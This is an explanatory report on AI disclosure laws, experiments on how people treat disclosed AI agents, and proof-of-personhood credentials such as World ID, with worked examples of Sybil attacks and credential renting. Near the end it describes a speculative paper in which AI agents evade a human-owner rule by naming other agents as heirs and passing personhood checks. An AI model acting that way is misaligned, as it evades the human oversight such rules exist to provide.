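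These duties leave a gap in online discussion. Suppose somebody with no professional interest has a chatbot write thirty comments against a hospital charge, then pastes them into a forum under thirty names. The AI never interacts directly with the readers, so the duty to tell them they are dealing with an AI doesn't apply. The use is probably personal, which would exempt it from the duty to label the text. The chatbot's provider must still mark the text, but readers will learn of the mark only if the forum looks for it. The Commission encourages platforms to help people detect AI content, but the Act doesn't make a platform responsible merely for hosting it.

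### How people respond to disclosure

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested how disclosure affects people's choices when money is at stake. They had 2,905 people play five standard economic games online. An early version of ChatGPT could make one player's decisions, but that player still received the winnings. Some participants chose one move for when a human was deciding and one for when ChatGPT was. Others chose a single move, knowing that their partner might have handed the decision to ChatGPT but not whether they had.

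| Behaviour | Towards a human's decision | Towards ChatGPT's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Average offer when dividing 10 units | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Participants treated their partners worse when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding, even though a person would bear the loss. When they didn't know, they behaved much as they did towards humans. The design may exaggerate the effect of disclosure, because asking the same person for one move against a human and another against ChatGPT encourages them to choose different moves.

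Their wariness was sensible in some games but not in others. In the Stag Hunt, two players who cooperate get 8 units each, while someone who refuses to cooperate with a cooperative partner gets only 5. ChatGPT always cooperated, so players who distrusted it earned 3 units less than they could have. In the trust game, however, ChatGPT tended to return little of the money that players sent it, so distrust protected them. Participants knew that an AI would decide, but not how it would behave. Dvorak and colleagues therefore suggest combining disclosure with measures such as independent testing of AI systems.

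Participants also handed over slightly more decisions to ChatGPT when their partners wouldn't find out, 41 per cent compared with 38 per cent otherwise. This secret use was hard to detect. The researchers paid another 647 people for correctly picking ChatGPT's decision from a pair. When these people saw only the decisions, they beat chance only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 56 per cent correct. When they could also read a reason for each decision, they beat chance in four of the five games, because ChatGPT's reasons were usually more technical.

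Disclosure made less difference in a group discussion. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-based bot broadens the range of arguments in online discussions*, tested ArgumentBot, a program that looks for arguments nobody has raised and introduces one with the words "Have you considered". Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI, and the bot intervened up to three times. In the second of two experiments, with 2,611 participants, the researchers varied the bot's name.

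| Name shown to the group | Average number of different arguments |
|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 |

The AI moderator still broadened the discussion, and adding "AI" to the name made no statistically significant difference in either role. The label may still have weakened the moderator's influence somewhat, since the moderator added 2.0 arguments to the average without the label and 1.2 with it. Participants were less likely to feel that the discussion represented a wide range of views when the bot moderated, whether or not it had the label.

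The two experiments are compatible because a player in an economic game depends on what the partner will do, while a participant in a discussion can consider an argument without trusting whoever raised it. Neither experiment tested whether disclosure makes a sales pitch or a political message less persuasive.

### Deceivers and unlabelled accounts

The people with the strongest reason to hide an AI agent are also the least likely to obey a disclosure rule. A romance scammer is already breaking the law, so another offence won't deter them. A small company may also take the risk. If it has a 1 per cent chance of paying a maximum fine of €60,000, the expected cost of hiding its AI is only €600.

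The EU places the duty on whoever provides the system, so the rule can still reach many people who wouldn't otherwise disclose that they're using AI. If a commercial chatbot always identifies itself when asked, a user can't make it pass as human just by writing a persona prompt. Connecticut's and Washington's requirements work similarly. But someone with technical skill can download a model and build an agent without these restrictions. The EU's duty covers open-source systems too, though a fraudster who builds one is unlikely to comply.

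Disclosure rules are also harder to enforce when people can't recognize AI agents, because an authority can't punish a use that nobody has noticed. But investigators can get better evidence than a judge in a Turing test has, since they can question a company's employees and check its server records to find out what answered its customers. The rules are therefore likely to work better on identifiable businesses than on anonymous accounts.

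Partial compliance may also lead readers to trust unlabelled accounts too much. Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are machines. Honest operators run 80 of these and deceivers run 20. A disclosure rule comes into force, and only the honest operators obey it.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled accounts | 1,000 | 920 |
| Machines among them | 100 (10%) | 20 (2.2%) |
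| Deceivers' machines among them | 20 (2.0%) | 20 (2.2%) |

Now that honest operators label their AI agents, an unlabelled account is much more likely than before to belong to a person, and readers have good reason to presume that it does. But it is no less likely to be an AI run by someone who wants to deceive them, so readers who become less careful because of the labels will be easier to deceive.

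Slight evidence suggests that people would react this way. When Jakesch and colleagues told participants that AI had written some of the Airbnb profiles, trust shifted towards hosts whose profiles seemed human. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, participants treated partners who had chosen not to use ChatGPT slightly better than human partners who had not been given the choice, though the difference may be due to chance. Neither experiment tested the reaction directly, because neither included machines that evaded a labelling rule.

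Accusations would also become less reliable. Among 100 machines and 900 people, a judge who catches 80 per cent of machines and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of people would correctly accuse 80 machines and wrongly accuse 90 people. If the rule left only 20 machines unlabelled, the same judge would correctly accuse 16 of them and still wrongly accuse 90 people. Platforms can reduce both problems by explaining that a missing label proves nothing, but this also limits how much the label can increase trust.

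### Honest users, shared authorship and anonymity

Dvorak and colleagues' games show that people who disclose an AI agent may get worse treatment than people who hide one. Someone who relies on AI to write in a second language could lose out by being honest. This is a reason to enforce the rule evenly, since honest people lose most when their competitors can safely hide their AI. It is also a reason to use precise labels, since "An AI translated this message" gives readers less cause for doubt than "AI-generated".

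No label can perfectly separate human from machine authorship. California's bot law covers an account only if "all or substantially all" of its actions or posts are not the result of a person, as Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) explains. An account that software runs most of the day might escape this definition if a person writes a third of its posts. It is also unclear whether approving a machine's draft makes a post "the result of a person".

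The European Commission instead asks who is really conducting the conversation. Customer service workers who use AI to help write replies don't have to disclose it if they properly review the replies and send them as the customer's main contact. It isn't enough that a human could step in. Some cases remain doubtful, such as a worker who approves a reply every ten seconds. But this approach focuses on whether a person has read the customer's message and will stand by the answer, which customers may well care about.

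Disclosure rules also raise concerns about anonymous speech. Somebody who criticises their employer under a pseudonym could lose their job if they had to reveal who they are. A rule that only requires a bot to say it is a bot need not expose anyone. Article 50 requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI system, but under the Commission's guidance, agents should also disclose whom they act for. If authorities applied the guidance strictly, a person who used an agent to post under a pseudonym might have to give up the pseudonym.

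People who don't use AI could also lose their anonymity if platforms enforced the rule by making suspected users prove they are human. A platform that asked for a passport would learn who the user was. It could avoid this if it were able to accept a credential that proves a user is human without revealing their name.

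## Proving that an account belongs to a person

Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a real and distinct person, ideally without revealing which one. The evidence comes from outside the conversation, so a machine can't fake it by writing more like a human. The idea draws on research into anonymous credentials from the 1980s onward and on later experiments with blockchains, which are shared databases that no single organisation has to run. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) gave the proposal its current form. It relies on AI being unable, as of 2024, to pass as a person offline or to break the best cryptography. The cryptography assumption holds only as long as designers choose codes that neither people nor machines have learned to break.

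Proof of personhood differs from three more familiar checks. Identification establishes which person is behind an account, which most forums don't need to know. An age check establishes only that a user is old enough. Buza and Taha (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, describe a Turkish regulation that requires social networks to verify users' ages and bar children under 15. A 14-year-old who fails the check is still a person, and an adult could pass it for ten separate accounts. A CAPTCHA is a small puzzle, such as reading distorted letters, meant to be easy for people and hard for software. AI systems can now solve many of these puzzles, and bots can also forward them to human workers for a fraction of a cent each. Even a CAPTCHA that only humans could solve would not limit how many accounts one person can open.

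### One person, many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. If 1,000 accounts vote on a forum rule, someone who controls 600 of them can decide the result alone, whether or not software runs any of them. Checking that every account has a human behind it would not help, because the same human is behind all 600. The service also needs to check that each account belongs to a different person.

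In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur studied the problem in networks that protect data by spreading it over many computers. The protection fails if one attacker secretly controls most of them. Douceur proved that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. Any practical scheme must therefore trust somebody to check that people are distinct, and much of the dispute over proof of personhood is about whom to trust.

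Donath remarked that some people claim one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". AI agents have largely removed the limit of time and energy, and proof of personhood is an attempt to set a new limit.

### How a credential can hide its holder

A credential with a serial number would let websites compare records and track its holder across sites. Adler and colleagues want to make this impossible, even if the websites and the issuer pool all their data. They sketch a suitable system in five steps.

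1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government, a charity or a company, and presents evidence of being human.
2. The issuer checks that this person has not enrolled before. If it relies on passports, it can keep a list of the numbers already used without recording which credential each one led to.
3. The applicant's phone creates a private key and a matching public key, both of which are very large numbers. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The phone keeps the private key secret, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys.
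4. When the person opens an account somewhere, the phone proves that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list, without revealing which.
5. The phone also calculates a tag from the private key and the name of the service. The service stores the tag and refuses to open a second account for it.

Step 4 requires a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a friend who can't tell red from green. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anyone who sees the colours can always say whether the friend swapped them, while a bluffer would be right half the time, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 rounds right. The friend ends up convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red. Credentials replace the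 colours with arithmetic challenges that only the holder of a listed private key can reliably answer.

The tag, which cryptographers call a nullifier, can be written as:

tag = H(private key, service)

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string that nobody can feasibly reverse. It always gives the same output for the same input, so a person who returns to a forum produces the same tag and can't open a second account. The same person's tag at a dating site looks unrelated to the forum tag. The phone must also prove that the tag comes from the same private key as in step 4, or a user could invent a new tag each time.

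A forum can therefore ban someone permanently without ever learning their name. According to World DAO's copy of the white paper for World ID, the largest such scheme, a proof hides its holder among everyone who has enrolled, which protects the holder well if millions have enrolled but very little if only twelve have. The white paper also assumes that the private key doesn't leak. Anyone who obtained the key could calculate the holder's tag for every service, so a government that seized a phone and demanded websites' records could find every account the phone's owner had opened with the credential.

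If someone loses a phone and the issuer replaces the private key that was on it, the holder gets new tags and can open new accounts. A banned user could therefore return by pretending to have lost a phone. Designers can prevent this by calculating the tag from something permanent, such as a passport number, but a plain hash of a passport number is easy to crack. There are only a billion nine-digit numbers, and a computer that tries a million a second would get through them in about 17 minutes.

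The usual remedy is to add a secret that a server holds. *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF*, which proposes making such tags from ordinary online accounts, splits the work among several servers because a single server could run the same search itself. In the version that Ethereum IPTF describes, the user disguises the number before sending it, and a minimum number of servers must each do part of the calculation. The servers also need to limit requests, or an outsider could ask them about every possible number.

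### Ways of enrolling people

The cryptography can't correct a mistake at enrolment. If an issuer gives somebody two credentials, both will produce perfectly valid proofs.

| Method | Who can enrol | How someone could enrol twice | Privacy risk | Who has control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Nearly anyone who can reach a scanner | Fool or tamper with the scanner | Nobody can replace an iris after a leak | Whoever runs the scanners and the comparison |
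| Government documents | Anyone with accepted papers | Use a forgery, or papers from two countries | The state may learn who enrolled | The state |
| Meeting in person | People who can attend | Persuade an organiser to invent attendees | Others see who came | Local organisers |
| Vouching | People with contacts already enrolled | Get vouched for in two separate social circles | The scheme records who knows whom | Members, and whoever chose the first of them |

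Biometric enrolment is harder than unlocking a phone, because the system has to compare each newcomer with everybody already enrolled. Suppose it mistakes two different people for the same person once in a million comparisons. With 17.9 million people enrolled, a newcomer would wrongly match about 18 of them, and the system would turn almost everyone away. To wrongly refuse only 1 per cent of newcomers, it could make at most one such error in about 1.8 billion comparisons. The operator can reduce wrongful refusals by demanding a closer match, but this makes it easier for somebody to enrol twice.

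Documents avoid that problem but exclude the roughly 850 million people who, according to Adler and colleagues, have no official identification. AI can also produce a convincing photo of a driving licence, though many passports have a chip containing digitally signed data that software can check. Developers have already turned these passports into credentials that reveal almost nothing about the holder, and British Columbia's government issues a similar "Person Credential". A digital identity card or wallet doesn't necessarily offer this privacy. Estonia's national card, for instance, lets people sign contracts online but doesn't hide who is signing.

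Meeting in person works best if all the meetings happen at the same time, since nobody can attend two at once. Organisers of these "pseudonym parties" don't need to ask for names. Vouching is more convenient but does less to ensure that each person has only one account, because colleagues and cousins may each vouch for the same person without knowing that the others have. Schemes that relied on neither a government nor a scanner were still small when Adler and colleagues wrote. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena had several thousand.

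Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential, so that no single institution can shut anyone out. However, this loosens the limit on how many accounts a person can open. If a forum accepts credentials from three issuers and can't compare them, one person may be able to open three accounts.

### World ID and its customers

World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises with a spherical device called an orb. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World. *Personhood credentials* lists three corresponding authors, two of them affiliated with OpenAI, but states that it endorses no particular system.

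World had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. By April 2026 it had about 17.9 million, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). People can verify themselves with a selfie, a government document or an orb scan, and each company that uses World ID decides which to require. A selfie is much weaker evidence of a distinct human than an orb scan, so how much a World ID verification proves depends on the method used.

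On 17 April 2026, World announced World ID 4.0 and a list of partners. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* explains that the new version replaced a credential tied to one device with an account that works on several, and added single-use tags to prevent tracking across sites. Accounts by Axios and World show that the partners were at very different stages.

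| Company | Use of World ID | Stage in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tinder | Badge for profiles with a verified human | Expanding from a Japanese pilot to other markets, including the United States |
| Vercel | Human approval of steps in automated work | Live |
| Docusign | Proof that a signer is human | Testing |
| VanEck | Checks on employees, with an orb in the office | Testing |
| Zoom | Check that a caller is the expected person | Announced |
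| Okta | Check that a human stands behind an AI agent | Planned |

World has since opened its identity app to people in more than 150 countries, though its "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an orb (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). In September 2026, it released free software for zero-knowledge proofs, including age checks (McConvey, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*, 2026). In October, it launched a service for banks. The number of partners shows commercial interest, but not whether a platform such as Tinder has fewer fake profiles than before. Finding that out would require comparing markets with and without the badge.

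### What regulators have objected to

In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, ordered Tools for Humanity to stop collecting and processing personal data in Spain. According to the AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* (2024), the company made a binding promise not to resume until the authority in Bavaria, where the company has its main European establishment, reached a final decision.

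On 19 December 2024, the Bavarian Data Protection Authority found that the identification procedure posed "fundamental data protection risks" for many people, and World appealed (Euronews, 2024). The decision orders the Worldcoin Foundation to erase iris codes collected between 24 July 2023 and 13 December 2024 if it still compares newcomers with them. The foundation must erase them within a week of the decision becoming definitive (Bavarian Data Protection Authority, 2025).

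This order exposes a conflict between erasing data and preventing duplicates, because an issuer that has deleted every trace of somebody's iris can't recognise that person if they come back for a second credential. In a letter that AEPD (2026) quotes, World describes a new way of making the comparison, which it says can verify people without transferring or storing sensitive biometric data. The AEPD still warned the company on 13 February 2026, days before a planned relaunch in Barcelona, that its iris scanning could break European data protection law. PPC Land notes that the warning was neither a fine nor a finding that the company had broken the law.

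Kenya's High Court went further, ruling against the project in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* on 5 May 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the court held that people's consent was not valid because Worldcoin had offered them cryptocurrency tokens for their biometric data. It also found that Worldcoin had collected data without the required registration and sent them abroad unlawfully. The court gave the companies seven days to delete all biometric data from Kenyan residents, under the data protection commissioner's supervision, according to the law firm Michalsons. The commissioner's office later confirmed the deletion, Techpoint Africa reports.

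Other identity companies have had similar trouble. Rijo (2026), in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*, reports that Yoti stopped offering its app to new users in Spain after the AEPD fined it €950,000 over biometrics, though an appeal could bring the app back. These decisions concern how companies collected and handled data, and none rules out a personhood credential that people obtain by other means.

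### What 10,000 accounts would cost

If a platform allows one account per credential, an operator who wants 10,000 accounts needs 10,000 credentials. Since an AI agent can't enrol, the operator has to rent or steal them from people:

cost of the attack = number of accounts × price of renting a credential

At an assumed $20 each, 10,000 accounts would cost $200,000. If the platform accepted credentials from three issuers separately, the operator would still need 10,000 credentials but could get them from 3,334 people, with up to three from each.

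The price alone wouldn't stop a profitable fraud, since romance scammers already pay $70 to $100 for an identity. But credentials would make bans harder to get around. The swindler imagined earlier had to replace 500 accounts a day after victims reported them. With credentials, that would take 500 people a day whom the platform had never banned, or 182,500 a year. Even an operator with plenty of money would struggle to find that many willing people.

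The cost would be minor for a small operation. The University of Zurich's researchers used 34 accounts on Reddit, which would have cost $680 at the same price. The 17 invented respondents who could reverse a one-point lead in a poll would cost $340, although the operator would still have to get them into the survey. Limiting the number of accounts also doesn't stop a few accounts from posting heavily, as four did on Moltbook, but a platform can use the tag to limit activity too. If it allowed each person 20 comments a day, those four would have needed about four and a half years to post their 131,399 comments.

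### The holder and the writer

A credential that certifies its holder as a person can't show who wrote a message, because the holder may paste in text from a chatbot, or open an account and then let an AI agent run it. Platforms can forbid this, but to enforce the rule they would have to detect the agent from its behaviour, which the credential was meant to make unnecessary.

Adler and colleagues accept that somebody could hand a verified dating profile to an AI, but reply that a swindler with one profile does less harm than a swindler with hundreds. This is a good reply for fraud and propaganda that depend on having many accounts. It offers little to the person talking to the swindler, because a badge shows only that a human once linked a credential to the account. The badge also doesn't show that the holder is telling the truth.

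Checking people at the moment of use helps show that an account's owner is the one using it. In the Zoom system that World describes, software compares three images of a caller's face: a signed picture from the original orb scan, a fresh selfie and the live video that other participants see. A match is good evidence that the enrolled person is on the call. But the system doesn't analyse sound, so it wouldn't detect a synthetic voice, and the caller could be reading out an AI's answers. The check also identifies a particular person, which suits a business meeting better than an anonymous forum.

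### Rented and coerced credentials

Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if platforms don't limit how often people can use a credential. People would verify accounts one after another and hand the accounts to machines. A limit makes a credential scarcer and gives its holder more reason to keep it, and an expiry date forces anyone renting it to go back to the holder regularly. But someone who needs money and rarely uses the services loses little by renting out their credential. Requiring a face scan at every login would make renting harder, but it would also annoy other users and collect more biometric data.

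Forced use is harder to prevent. The managers of a scam compound could make 300 trafficked workers enrol and then keep their phones. Renewal checks wouldn't help, since the workers are on the premises and can be made to renew. The managers would have only 300 credentials, though, and platforms would gradually ban them all. Workers who escaped would still be banned for fraud they had been forced to commit, so a fair system would need to let them appeal without giving up their anonymity.

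### People without a credential

Some people can't get a credential because they have no identity documents or live far from an iris-scanning orb, and others don't trust any issuer with their data. A hostile government could also deny credentials to its critics. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers and keeping basic services open to people who haven't verified themselves.

Voluntary verification still affects those who don't take part. Suppose a forum has 950 people and 50 machines, and only people can verify.

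| People who verify | Unverified people | Machines | Share of unverified accounts that are machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 60% | 380 | 50 | 12% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |

As more people verify their accounts, readers have more reason to suspect people who haven't, even though those people have done nothing differently. The resulting pressure to verify could make a voluntary credential compulsory in practice, which is a reason to make enrolment easy before platforms display badges.

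### What the cryptography leaves visible

The tags prevent websites from linking accounts through the credential, but websites can still link them through browser settings, internet addresses or the writing itself. Language models can recognise some prolific writers by their prose, so it may be possible to link a writer's two pseudonyms however good the cryptography is. A dishonest website could also claim that a credential needs renewing and ask for a photo of the user's passport.

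People also have to trust the issuer, which could add invented keys to its list. The zero-knowledge proofs for those keys would be valid, because a proof shows only that a key is on the list. Outside auditors could compare the number of keys with enrolment records, but an issuer that keeps few records to protect privacy gives them less to check. Raising money can add to the problem, because an issuer that needs to show investors rapid growth has less reason to turn away doubtful applicants. World is linked to a cryptocurrency, and Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, reports that its foundation sold tokens in July 2026 to pay for expansion.

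### Agents that act for a verified person

A credential can also help an honest AI agent. Somebody who wants an agent to buy concert tickets could use their credential to authorise it, for example to spend up to €100 before Friday. The ticket seller would check the authorisation and the holder's tag to confirm that a distinct person had authorised the agent, and could count the tickets bought by all of that person's agents.

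Adler and colleagues point out a similar use in online auctions. A seller can send several agents to bid against a genuine buyer and push up the price. If every bidder needs a tag, the auction site can see that one person is behind all the agents, without knowing who. The seller would have to rent more credentials to continue.

Products of this kind are only beginning to appear. Vercel's customers can already make an automated process wait for a verified human's approval. Okta's planned product, Human Principal, would let a service check whether a human is behind an agent and limit how much that person's agents can do in total. World's October offer to banks also includes checks on AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). An approval step proves that somebody approved an action, but not that they understood it. Someone who gets 200 requests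 a day may well approve them all without reading them.

An anonymous credential shows that some person is responsible for an agent, but not which person. A website can suspend the credential, but a customer who has lost money to the agent needs the person's name to sue. The European Commission's guidance that agents should disclose whom they act for may also require more than an anonymous credential. For larger transactions, an agent would probably need to carry proof of its owner's identity as well.

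*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents whose owners have died, considers a rule that every agent must have a human owner. Without a working proof of personhood, an agent could get around the rule by naming another agent as its heir. Even with one, the rule would fail whenever an agent passed the check, and the paper predicts that agents will get better at passing such checks. Credentials that expire unless the owner renews them in person would at least stop an agent from using a dead owner's credential indefinitely.
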